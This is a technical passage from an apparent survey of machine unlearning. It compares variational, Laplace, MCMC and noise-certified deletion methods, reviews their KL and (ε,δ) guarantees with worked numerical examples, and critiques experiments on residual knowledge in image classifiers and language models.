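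The final experiment deleted 10,000 random images from Fashion-MNIST's 60,000, treating only the 650 weights of the network's last layer as random and keeping the rest fixed. Thresholds of $10^{-9}$ or more made unlearning insignificant, as expected with 650 parameters. With no threshold, the reversed divergence brought the predictions closer to those of the retrained model, while the evidence upper bound moved them further away. Few of the predicted classes changed, however. The reversed-divergence update changed the predicted class for 78 of 10,000 test images, and only 12 of the new predictions matched the retrained model's. The retrained model kept the same fixed weights, so this comparison cannot detect any influence the deleted images had on those weights.

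### Updating the mean and the width directly

Fu and colleagues avoid the stand-in in the variational algorithm of their 2021 framework. They apply the influence-function argument to the means and standard deviations of a factored Gaussian, and estimate in one step how both would change if the deleted data had zero weight.

In the measurement example, this step moves the mean to −0.2, as the shifting algorithm does, and increases the standard deviation by 5% (the correct increase is 5.4%). The width's contribution to the KL divergence falls from 0.0027 to 0.00002 nats, but the total is still 0.22 nats because the error in the mean has not changed. A more flexible family therefore closes the geometric gap but does not reduce the remainder term.

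The target here is the factored Gaussian that variational inference would have fitted to the retained data. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the updated means and standard deviations, and suppose that all standard deviations lie between $M_1$ and $M_2$. Fu and colleagues prove that the algorithm performs ε-knowledge removal with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2M_1^2}\Big(2(M_1+M_2)\,\|\Delta\|_1+\|\Delta\|_2^2\Big)$$

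There is no geometric gap because the processed and retrained distributions belong to the same family. For one deleted example, $\Delta$ is of order $1/N^2$ under the paper's convexity and smoothness assumptions, and Fu and colleagues conclude that ε is also of order $1/N^2$. That conclusion treats $M_1$ as a constant, although standard deviations usually shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. When they do, the formula gives an ε of order $N^{-3/2}$, which still goes to zero, but more slowly.

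The paper tests the algorithm on a Bayesian neural network for Fashion-MNIST. Removal took 5.0 seconds and retraining took 338, so removal was about 68 times faster, compared with about 10 times for the Langevin version. Nearly all of that difference arises because variational training itself is much slower. After removal, the network's classification errors were similar to those of a retrained one, but the paper gives no KL divergence for it.

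Rawat and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on a peak of the posterior with a precision equal to the curvature there. To delete data, they find a peak $\hat\theta$ of the stand-in and subtract the curvature that the deleted data contribute at that point:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}+\nabla^2\log p(S'\mid\hat\theta)$$

In the spam filter, this works very well if the optimiser stays at the nearby peak. The new centre is 4.43 and the new precision is 5.8, close to the correct value of 6. But the method as defined uses the highest peak, which is the false one, so a good result depends on a local search.

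Rawat and colleagues deleted the middle 200 of 300 points in the sine-wave experiment and found that the Laplace update moved the predicted curve less than the variational update did but represented the uncertainty better. Both updates were highly sensitive to the setting that balances forgetting against staying close to the original. When the pull toward the original was weak, the variational update produced a curve that missed one of the retained clusters.

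They also give an example in which removing an observation from the Laplace approximation doesn't leave a valid distribution. The prior is proportional to $e^{-\theta^4+1.5\theta^2}$, and two observations contribute likelihoods of $e^{-(\theta+1)^2}$ and $e^{-(\theta-1)^2}$. The exact posterior is proportional to $e^{-\theta^4-0.5\theta^2}$, and its Laplace approximation is proportional to $e^{-0.5\theta^2}$. Dividing the approximation by either likelihood leaves a factor of $e^{+0.5\theta^2}$, which grows without limit, so the result cannot be normalized. The approximation dropped the $\theta^4$ term that would have prevented this.

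With many parameters, subtracting curvature can also make the precision negative in some directions. This cannot happen at an exact peak with an exact Hessian, but neither is usually available for neural networks. Repeated deletions make the problem worse because each update carries over the errors of the last. Deletion is harder still when the prior was fitted to the data, because dividing by the likelihood doesn't remove the deleted data's influence on the prior.

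### A common form for the objectives

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, show that the evidence upper bound has the same form as the earlier objective of Golatkar and colleagues. Each is a loss plus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference distribution $r$. PAC-Bayesian theory uses such sums to bound a model's expected loss $L$ on new data. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

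$$\mathbb E_q[L]\le\mathbb E_q[\hat L]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)+\frac1\beta\log\frac{\xi}{\alpha}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\xi$ is a constant that does not depend on $q$. For Golatkar and colleagues' objective, $\hat L$ is the loss on the retained data and $r$ is the distribution of the noisy retrained network. For the evidence upper bound, $r$ is the full-data posterior, $\beta$ is $m$, and $\hat L$ is the average log-likelihood of the deleted data.

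This second choice is odd because it lowers the first term of a bound on test loss when the model predicts the deleted data worse, although deleted and test data normally come from the same population. The constant $\xi$ must compensate, and it contains an average of the inverse likelihood of the deleted data. For Gaussian measurements that follow the model, $\xi$ is infinite once two are deleted, essentially because averaging $1/p(z\mid\theta)$ over values $z$ drawn from $p(z\mid\theta)$ gives the integral of 1 over the whole line. Jose and Simeone do not try to bound $\xi$. Their result explains the form of the two objectives, but in this example it gives no information about the size of the test loss.

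They use the same KL criterion for removal as Fu and colleagues, and also propose an "amortised" version of variational unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues' method solves a new optimisation problem for every request. The amortised version instead trains one mapping from a model and its deleted data to an unlearned model, and reuses it for each request. Training minimises the average KL divergence over random datasets and random deletions, so the mapping could still perform badly on an unusual batch like the faulty measurements. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) also proposes learning the unlearning step.

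### What each guarantee is relative to

A small KL divergence is useful only if its target is the right one. For any processed distribution $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\tilde p\big)+\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{\tilde p(\theta)}{p_{S\setminus S'}(\theta)}\right]$$

A more flexible family or a better optimiser can reduce the first term on the right to zero. The second term depends on the error in the original fit, averaged over the region where the processed distribution now lies. Training did little to ensure that the fit is accurate there, and the fit becomes less reliable the further deletion moves the distribution. Rawat and colleagues warn that the stand-in is not guaranteed to be close to the true target.

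In the earlier example of a variational fit with half the right variance, the stand-in for the faulty batch is $\mathcal N(-0.105,\,1/1900)$. An algorithm that matched it perfectly would have a KL divergence of zero from the stand-in but 6.3 nats from the exact retained-data posterior, far more than the 0.22 nats left by an approximate shift of exact samples.

Like the exact posterior, a variational fit to the retained data is an acceptable target. However inaccurate it is, it contains nothing about the deleted data, and ε-knowledge removal allows this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues measured their results against such a fit. The stand-in, by contrast, comes from a fit to all the data, and division may not remove all of the deleted data's influence on that fit. If retraining also halved the variance, the perfect algorithm above would be 12.3 nats from the retrained fit.

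| Method | What it can change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting MCMC samples | Location | Exact retained-data posterior |
| Influence function for a variational fit | Mean and width of each parameter | Variational fit to the retained data |
| Evidence upper bound or reversed divergence, with a fitted posterior | Whatever the chosen family allows | Stand-in |
| Laplace unlearning | Centre and precision of a Gaussian | Stand-in, near one peak |
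| Amortised unlearning | Whatever the trained mapping allows | Retrained distribution, on average over random requests |

Montcho and colleagues conclude that a more accurate full-data posterior should give better deletion. For variational methods, improving the original fit may therefore help more than using a more elaborate update.

### Moving each sample separately

MCMC samples avoid the fitted density, and an algorithm can change their shape by moving each one differently. Chang and colleagues do this for a single left-out example. One of their transformations moves every sample downhill on the log-likelihood of the example to be removed:

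$$\theta'=\theta-h\,\nabla\log p(S'\mid\theta)$$

For the faulty batch, a step size of $h=0.001$ gives $\theta'=1.1\,\theta-0.2$. This moves the samples as far as the influence function does, but also spreads them out by 10%, almost twice the correct amount. A smaller step that spread them correctly would move the centre only halfway. Chang and colleagues therefore reweight the moved samples to correct the remaining error, which requires calculating how much the transformation stretches the space around each sample. They also tried matching the weighted moments of the samples and following the gradient of the KL divergence. No single transformation was always best, but a combination of them almost eliminated the need to refit the model. Deleting a large batch is harder because the weights vary more as the two posteriors move apart.

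Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of samples, called particles, towards regions of high probability while a repulsive force keeps them apart. *Forget-SVGD* (2021) applied it to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Compressed Particle-Based Federated Bayesian Learning and Unlearning* (2022) describes how the server repeatedly picks one of the participants who want their data forgotten, and that participant downloads the current particles and updates them to remove its contribution. The particles can represent distributions of any shape, and in experiments the method needed less time and communication than retraining.

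Some recent work on "unlearning" solves a different problem. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) shifts the distribution of a generator's outputs rather than a learned posterior. It penalises outputs in an unwanted region, which does not necessarily remove the influence of particular training examples from the parameters.

Other recent papers obtain stronger guarantees by estimating a single parameter vector instead of a posterior. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the trained estimate, the deleted data and a small sample of the retained data. The retained sample, which the stand-in methods lack, gives some check on errors in the starting model. For squared loss, the paper proves that its estimator is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method with the same information has a substantially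 smaller worst-case error. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) bounds the error of a Newton update and adds enough Gaussian noise to hide that error.

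## Do certificates based on added noise avoid these limits?

Like the method of Golatkar and colleagues, certified methods usually add random noise to the processed and retrained models until the two distributions overlap, instead of trying to match the shape of the retained-data posterior. The noise can close the geometric gap, but it also damages the model, and the damage grows with the number of parameters.

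In the measurement example, suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to every sample after the approximate shift, and compares the result with a retrained posterior that has received the same noise. The variances become 0.0110 and 0.0111, so the shapes are almost identical and the geometric gap falls from 0.0027 to 0.00003 nats. The error in the centre also matters less, and the total divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.022 nats. But the noise makes the retrained posterior as wide as one based on 90 measurements instead of 900.

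### From parameter error to certificate

Most certificates concern a single parameter vector. Let $v$ be the difference between the unlearned and retrained vectors, and add noise from $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ to both. If the unlearned model receives the noise $\xi$, the log-ratio of the two densities at the resulting point is

$$\frac{\|\xi+v\|^2-\|\xi\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{v^T\xi}{\sigma^2}$$

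The last term averages to zero, so the KL divergence is $\|v\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the squared distance over twice the variance. Doubling the noise's standard deviation divides the divergence by four.

The log-ratio is itself Gaussian, with variance $\|v\|^2/\sigma^2$, so very large values are extremely rare. This rules out the rare leaks that a small KL divergence can otherwise hide, and it is why added noise can give an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove that if the parameter error $\|v\|$ is at most $\Delta$, then for $\epsilon$ below 1 it is enough to use

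$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\max\left\{1,\;2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\right\}$$

For $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise must be about 20 times the parameter error. Suppose the model in the measurement example is the average. One influence-function step leaves an error of 0.0222, so $\sigma$ is 0.44, twice the distance that deletion should move the average. Deleting in ten batches leaves an error of 0.0024 and reduces $\sigma$ to about 0.05. A Newton step is exact here, so it needs no noise.

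The expected distance from the noiseless retrained model is at most $\sqrt{\Delta^2+\sigma^2d}$ for $d$ parameters. With a million parameters, the noise vector is about 20,000 times as long as the error it hides. Shifting the posterior leaves a KL divergence that grows with the number of parameters, while adding noise can keep the divergence fixed but then loses more accuracy as that number grows.

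*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* reports that small random changes to the first-layer weights of five pretrained models noticeably reduced their accuracy and altered some of their predictions.

### Choosing the noise

Noise does less harm if its covariance suits the problem. For linear models with retained feature vectors $a_i$, Doikov and Koloskova give the noise covariance $\sigma^2B^{-1}$, where $B=\sum_i a_ia_i^T$, and measure the error on the same scale. This puts more noise in directions that the retained data determine poorly. In linear regression with unit noise variance and a flat prior, $B^{-1}$ is the covariance of the retained-data posterior. With $\sigma=1$, adding this noise to the retrained estimate therefore amounts to sampling from that posterior, so there is no geometric gap.

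The type of noise also matters. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) pairs Gaussian noise with a criterion designed for it, and compares this method to an earlier one that used Laplace noise to satisfy a pure $\epsilon$ criterion. As the number of parameters $p$ grew, the performance gap between the Gaussian method and retraining shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt p$, while the gap for the Laplace method did not shrink.

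Fitting the noise to each deletion can reduce it further. In the measurement example, an influence-function step leaves an error of 0.0011 for an ordinary batch with an average of 0.1, so noise set for the faulty batch would be 20 times too large. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) calibrates the noise to the deleted example, but its full certificate for models trained with noise covers only ridge regression. A noise level that depends on the deleted data can also reveal something about them, such as whether they were unusual.

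### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, build the noise into training. Each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_R\Big(\theta_t-\eta\nabla f_S(\theta_t)+\sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\,W_t\Big)$$

where $f_S$ is the average loss, $W_t$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\Pi_R$ returns the parameters to a ball of radius $R$ if they leave it. Training continues until the distribution of $\theta$ settles. To delete examples, the developer replaces them with others and runs $K$ more steps. This resembles the continued sampling that Fu and colleagues used as a comparison, but it comes with a proof of how quickly the old data's influence fades.

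If the steps are small and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, choosing $\sigma^2=1/N$ makes the settled distribution approximately the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior on the ball. Chien and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ from the retrained distribution is at most

$$\rho_K\le\rho_0\,\exp\Big(-\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}R_k\Big)$$

where every rate $R_k$ is positive. Gradient steps draw the model towards its new target, and fresh noise hides part of the remaining difference. If the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere and each example's gradient is at most $M$, the starting value satisfies $\rho_0\le4\alpha m^2M^2/(\mu\sigma^2N^2)$. Deleting a few examples from a large dataset therefore starts very close to the target.

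Suppose we replace the faulty batch with ordinary measurements averaging −0.2222. The number of measurements stays at 1000 and the noise level is fixed, so the old and new distributions have the same width and there is no geometric gap. With a step size of 0.01, about 450 steps reduce the KL divergence from 24.7 to 0.0027 nats, and further steps keep reducing it. Training from $\theta=1$ would take about 620 steps, so the saving is modest for this unusual batch. Replacing one ordinary measurement with another changes the distribution by only about 0.001 nats on average, so it needs no steps to meet the same target.

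The experiments used logistic regression on handwritten digits and on features from a pretrained image network. For one deleted example, a single unlearning step gave accuracy similar to retraining for 10,000 steps. Deleting 100 examples at once with $\epsilon=1$ took up to about 2500 steps.

The proof also covers smooth non-convex losses, but the guaranteed rate is then exponentially small. With $R=1$, $\sigma=1$ and a step size of 0.01, the formula could require more than $10^{89}$ steps to halve the divergence. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose for practical use.

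### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting how far each step can move the model. Their main algorithm starts from a model trained in any way, shortens its parameter vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer, and repeats

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\xi_{t+1},\qquad \xi_{t+1}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

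Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, $\Pi_{C_1}$ limits its length to $C_1$, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

Without weight decay, $T$ steps give $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning for $\epsilon<3\log(1/\delta)$ if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0+\gamma C_1T\big)^2$$

The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. The two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart, and each gradient step adds at most $2\gamma C_1$ to the distance. Each of the $T$ noise draws masks an equal share of the total distance. The divergence depends on the sum of the squared shares, which is the squared total divided by $T$. The bound holds without convexity or smoothness because clipping limits the size of every gradient.

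The noise variance per step, $\sigma^2$, is smallest when $T=C_0/(\gamma C_1)$, where it equals $36\gamma C_0C_1\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. Adding all the noise at once would require a variance of about $8C_0^2\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, but the variances over all $T$ steps add up to $36C_0^2\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, about 4.5 times as much. Spreading out the noise helps only because the gradient steps in between can undo some of its damage.

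Koloskova and colleagues also tested a variant that clips the whole parameter vector at every step. They deleted a random tenth of the data, with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, and then fine-tuned without noise. The table shows how many passes through the data a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 parameters needed to reach each accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Gradient clipping | Parameter clipping |
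|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning had a smaller advantage over retraining when training was limited to a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen, publicly pretrained network. To reach 60% on CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning needed 32 passes and retraining needed 34.

### Where does the head start come from?

In one CIFAR-10 run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning the model's accuracy overtook that of retraining. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that useful information survived in the weights, but their published settings suggest a different explanation. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\lambda=50$, weight decay halves the parameters at every step, so after 30 steps only about a billionth of their original values remains, far less than the added noise.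 The model's advantage may come from the noise providing a better starting point than the usual random initialisation.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, show why the certificate makes unlearning unlikely to be much faster than retraining. The proof covers any two starting models of length at most $C_0$, including a random one. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses some accuracy target in 10% of runs. With $\epsilon=1$, the same procedure from a random model can miss it in at most about 27% of runs. If the procedure were much faster than retraining, it would therefore also be a fast way to train from scratch. If no such training method exists, an unlearning method whose certificate holds for any of these starting models can't both preserve accuracy and be much faster than retraining.

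They also tested the method on ViT-Tiny, an image model with several million parameters. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of further fine-tuning did not restore it. Dolgova and Stich propose adding noise to one block of parameters at a time and replacing the limit $C_0$ with half the likely distance between the original and retrained models. With these changes, accuracy fell much less in their experiments. But the developer has to estimate that distance without retraining, and the certificate is valid only if the estimate is large enough.

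### Unlearning without the original data

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, consider a developer who no longer has the retained data. Their method uses the trained model, the deleted data and a surrogate dataset that resembles the original. It takes a Newton step, using the surrogate to approximate the Hessian. It computes the gradient on the retained data from the deleted data, because the two gradients cancel at the trained optimum.

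The method then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error. The bound on this error increases with the total variation distance between the original and surrogate data distributions. Since that distance is unknown, the method replaces it with the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. This KL divergence compares two distributions of data, with the surrogate first, whereas ε-knowledge removal compares two distributions of models.

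They estimate this divergence in two parts. For the labels, they compare the predictions of the original model with those of a model trained on the surrogate. For the inputs, they use the original classifier to generate artificial examples by Langevin sampling, and then train a network $T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{surrogate}}\big[T(x)\big]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\big[e^{T(x)}\big]$$

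The largest value over all functions $T$ is the KL divergence between the surrogate and generated inputs. A network that misses the maximum therefore underestimates this divergence, apart from sampling error. The generated examples may also differ from the real ones, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

The certificate still holds if the estimate is too high, though the model receives more noise than it needs, but the stated $\epsilon$ may be false if the estimate is too low. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 nats, the true value is 0.5, and the term with the data distance dominates the error bound. The noise is half as large as the proof requires, so a stated $\epsilon$ of 0.5 should be about 1, and the bound on the KL divergence between the models is four times larger. The guarantee weakens gradually as the underestimate grows, but the developer doesn't know by how much.

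The developer could more safely skip the estimate and use 1 in the formula, because total variation distance is never more than 1. In this example, that would require about 3.2 times as much noise as the estimate of 0.1 does. The certificate would still depend on the loss being strongly convex and smooth, with known constants. Basaran and colleagues tuned these constants in each experiment and acknowledge that this may make the certification approximate.

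Their linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network had test accuracies within 1.5 percentage points of those of retrained models on three image datasets. They also tested small convolutional networks, but these don't satisfy the convexity assumption, so those results have no certificate.

### How accurate and how fast can certified unlearning be?

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, find the best accuracy that any $(\epsilon,\delta)$ method can guarantee. They measure excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible. For up to $m$ deletions, chosen in the worst way, the best achievable excess risk is of order

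$$\frac1N+\Big(\frac mN\Big)^2e^{-2\epsilon/(d+2)}$$

up to a factor that depends on how much the curvature varies. The first term is the usual sampling error. The second is the cost of unlearning, which for exact retraining is $(m/N)^2$. With 100 parameters and $\epsilon=1$, the exponential factor is 0.98, so approximate unlearning can improve this term by only about 2%. Unless $\epsilon$ is comparable to the number of parameters, noise-based certificates can save time compared with retraining but can't substantially improve worst-case accuracy.

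A Newton step with added noise increases the loss by a further amount of order $d^2m^4/(\epsilon^2N^4)$. This is smaller than the increase from exact retraining when the number of deletions $m$ is below about $\epsilon N/d$, ignoring constants. For $N=50{,}000$ examples, $d=512$ parameters and $\epsilon=1$, the limit is about 100 deletions.

The optimal algorithm also shows that a large $\epsilon$ guarantees little. On most runs, it returns a model close to the original, which learned from the deleted data. The definition allows this because the reference procedure, which uses only the retained data, occasionally samples from a region wide enough to include such models. With one parameter and $\epsilon=10$, the algorithm returns a near-original model 99.9% of the time and still satisfies the definition.

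The bounds from Xie and colleagues answer a different question. They aim to correct the bias that bad data caused, so they don't require the result to be indistinguishable from a retrained model. For squared loss with $p$ parameters and a random sample of $n_r$ retained examples, their minimax optimal estimate differs from the retrained one by at most a constant times

$$\frac mN\,D\sqrt{\frac p{n_r}}$$

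where $D$ is the distance between the parameters that best fit the deleted data and those that best fit the retained data. This is the kind of error bound that noise calibration requires, but the theorem doesn't give a value for the constant, so a developer couldn't use it to set $\sigma$.

Doikov and Koloskova study the computation needed to make the error small enough for the noise to be tolerable. For regularized linear models, including logistic regression, they bound the number of Newton steps by an order of

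$$M\sqrt{\frac{m\,\pi}{N\mu}}+\log\frac{m\,\pi}{N\mu\Delta}$$

where $M$ measures how far the loss is from quadratic, $\mu$ is the strength of regularization and $\pi$ measures how badly the original model fits the deleted data. Reducing the error $\Delta$ by a factor of 20,000 adds only about 10 to the logarithm. In their bound for gradient descent, a large factor that depends on the data multiplies the logarithm. But each Newton step goes through all the retained data and solves a system with as many unknowns as there are parameters, which is impractical for large networks.

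### What the certificates compare, and at what scale

| Method | Reference distribution | Losses that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning | Noisy training on the dataset after replacement | Smooth losses, but practical only if strongly convex |
| Noisy fine-tuning | A retrained model after the same noisy fine-tuning | Any differentiable loss |
| Source-free Newton step | A retrained model plus the same noise | Smooth and strongly convex |
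| Repeated Newton steps | The exact retrained optimum plus the same noise | Convex losses of linear models |
| Regehr and colleagues' algorithm | Its own noisy output from the retained data alone | Smooth and strongly convex |

All of these references include noise, unlike an ordinary retrained model. This is acceptable for privacy, since the noisy reference was not trained on the deleted data either. But the certificate doesn't show whether the unlearned model is accurate, because two models that consist almost entirely of noise would also match.

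None of these experiments applied a certified method in full to a network larger than ViT-Tiny, and standard noisy fine-tuning ruined ViT-Tiny's accuracy. Larger pretrained networks appear only as frozen feature extractors, whose weights never depended on the deleted data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning and related methods, treats certifying large deep models as an unsolved problem.

### Second-order unlearning of language models

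Gu and colleagues worked with much larger models, up to the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT language model, but without a certificate. They started from Golatkar and colleagues' KL criterion and the same bound for two Gaussians of equal covariance. A Newton step makes this bound zero for a quadratic loss, but a language model's loss isn't quadratic, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that certified removal doesn't apply directly to language models.

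They approximated the inverse Hessian from up to 1024 gradients, dividing the parameters into blocks of 48 and treating different blocks as unrelated. Their first algorithm, Fisher Removal, multiplies the gradient on the deleted data by this approximate inverse and takes a step that makes those data less likely. It adds no noise, so with fixed random seeds the KL divergence from the retrained model is infinite unless the two models are identical.

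Gu and colleagues' second algorithm, Fisher Forgetting, adds Gaussian noise shaped by the approximate Hessian but takes no gradient step. A tuning parameter balances forgetting against accuracy, and they do not derive the noise level from a bound on the distance to a retrained model. They therefore judged removal by experiment, deleting 128 or 256 examples from models trained on four language datasets.

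Properly calibrated noise would badly degrade a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a noise vector with equal variance in every direction would be about a million times as long as the parameter error it had to hide.

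## Can a model meet the criterion and still hold knowledge of the deleted data?

A model can meet the KL criterion with a small ε and still know things that were in the deleted data, if the retained data also contain them. The model might also recognise slightly altered copies of the deleted examples, though a small ε limits what those copies can reveal. Outsiders might have no way to check that ε is small, because nobody can verify it by looking at a single model.

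### Altered copies of the deleted examples

Hsu and colleagues tested whether image classifiers still recognise deleted photographs after a small change to the pixels. For a deleted image $x$ with label $y$, they draw altered copies $x'$ from within a distance $\tau$ of $x$, and compare one unlearned model $m$ with one retrained model $a$:

$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

If this ratio is above 1, the unlearned model recognises the copies more often than the retrained one does, and Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge of the image. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they deleted 2000 images, half of one class, and made 100 noisy copies of each. Noisy gradient descent, one of the methods they tested, continues training on the retained data and adds noise to each step. It left residual knowledge of just over 7% of the deleted images when the noise in the copies had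 a standard deviation of 0.028 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The share peaked at 9.3% with less noise in the copies.

A small ε still limits what altered copies can reveal, because the model's answers on them are computed from its weights and the data-processing inequality therefore applies. If the KL divergence between the two weight distributions is 0.0027 nats, the chance of recognising any particular copy can differ by at most 3.7 percentage points between processed and retrained models. At 0.22 nats the limit is 33 points, which is loose enough to allow considerable residual knowledge. A guarantee that covered only the model's outputs on the original images would set no limit on altered copies.

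### How much would two retrained models differ?

The 7% figure needs a baseline, because two models retrained on the same data also differ. Training is random, so one of them will recognise more copies of some images and fewer of others. Hsu and colleagues score the retrained model only against itself, which gives a ratio of 1 by definition, rather than against a second retrained model.

The missing baseline could be as large as the reported effect. If two retrained models recognised different numbers of copies for 15% of the images, about 7.5% would have a ratio above 1 on average, since neither model has a systematic advantage. Averaging the ratio over images, as the paper's main figure does, also biases it upward. Suppose one retrained model recognises 40 of 100 copies of one image and 80 of another, and a second retrained model does the reverse. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average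 1.25. Swapping the models also gives 1.25, so each appears to have residual knowledge compared with the other.

The count may also miss some cases of residual knowledge. In a smaller experiment with 100 deleted images, the retrained model misclassified 13 of them unaltered, and a model unlearned with a linear approximation of the network misclassified 7. The unlearned model therefore correctly classified at least 6 images that the retrained model did not, yet the reported share with residual knowledge at zero noise is 0%. The ratio for these images has a zero in the denominator, so the calculation probably leaves them out.

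At a noise level of 0.028, the retrained CIFAR-10 model recognised on average 75% of the noisy copies, and the model unlearned by noisy gradient descent recognised 11%. The unlearned model's residual knowledge of a few images is therefore an exception to its general loss of ability on noisy images of that kind. The original model, which had trained on the deleted images, recognised 87%. Its lead over the retrained model was 10 percentage points on unaltered images and reached about 15 at moderate noise levels. Noisy copies therefore seem to be a somewhat more sensitive test for traces of training than the unaltered images, although this conclusion rests on only one retrained model.

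### Is disagreement inevitable?

Hsu and colleagues also argue that unlearned and retrained models must disagree somewhere near the deleted examples, even with an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ certificate. In their first proposition, they state that, with probability $2\delta/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$, the odds of finding a given adversarial example (an input altered to make a model fail) differ between the two models by a factor of at least $e^{2\epsilon}$.

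The proof of the proposition treats an upper bound as an exact value. A lemma shows that the likelihood ratio exceeds $e^{2\epsilon}$ in either direction with probability *at most* $2\delta/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$, and the proof then uses that bound as the exact probability. Exact unlearning is a counterexample, because it satisfies the definition for every choice of parameters and leaves no difference to detect. For $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the proposition implies a detectable difference 5% of the time.

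The second proposition uses high-dimensional geometry. It places all inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of its surface. An isoperimetric inequality then shows that nearly every point lies close to the region of disagreement. The share of the sphere further than $\tau$ from that region is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}$$

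A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 dimensions, so for $\tau=0.1$ this share is about one in seven million.

Hsu and colleagues say that their assumption is easy to satisfy when there are more than two classes. It doesn't hold for real photographs, since their CIFAR-10 models disagreed with the retrained one on only 10% to 18% of the unaltered deleted images. Nearly all points on the sphere look like random noise, and the paper doesn't measure agreement on such points. The geometric argument can work with a much weaker assumption, though. By the same inequality, if the models disagree on 1% of the sphere, at least half of all points are within 0.052 of that region. But these are mostly points that look like noise, and the inequality doesn't show whether a given deleted photograph is close to the region.

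The next step of the proof estimates how often the models disagree on an input. It wrongly assumes that any two models with different weights give different answers to that input, when different networks often give the same answer. Even if the proposition were correct, it would guarantee little, because it multiplies the result by the same factor $2\delta/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$, which is about 3 in 100,000 for $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

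Disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one is also a poor sign of remaining knowledge. Setting $\epsilon=\delta=0$ makes the two *distributions* of models identical, but individual models drawn from them can still disagree, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues write. If each retrained model has a 75% chance of recognising some image, two independent retrainings will disagree about it 37.5% of the time. An exactly unlearned model will disagree with a retrained one just as often.

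### Training the model not to recognise the copies

The proposed remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to keep its loss low on the retained data and raise its loss on altered copies of the deleted images. Ideally it would use copies that the model still classifies correctly, but the main experiments use one random noisy copy per image, which takes much less computation. On CIFAR-10, RURK differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.65 percentage points across four measures: accuracy on retained, deleted and test images, and resistance to a membership attack. This was the smallest gap of the nine methods tested, and a simpler method had the next smallest at 2.71.

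With little noise in the copies, RURK stayed close to retraining, but at a noise level of 0.028 it recognised only 44% of the copies, compared with 75% for the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues regard a ratio below 1 as tolerable because the model can no longer recognise the images. But unusually poor recognition around particular images can also reveal that someone asked for their deletion, and the KL criterion counts a difference in either direction. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing recognition over a wider neighbourhood makes the loss less smooth, which weakens any certificate based on noisy gradient descent.

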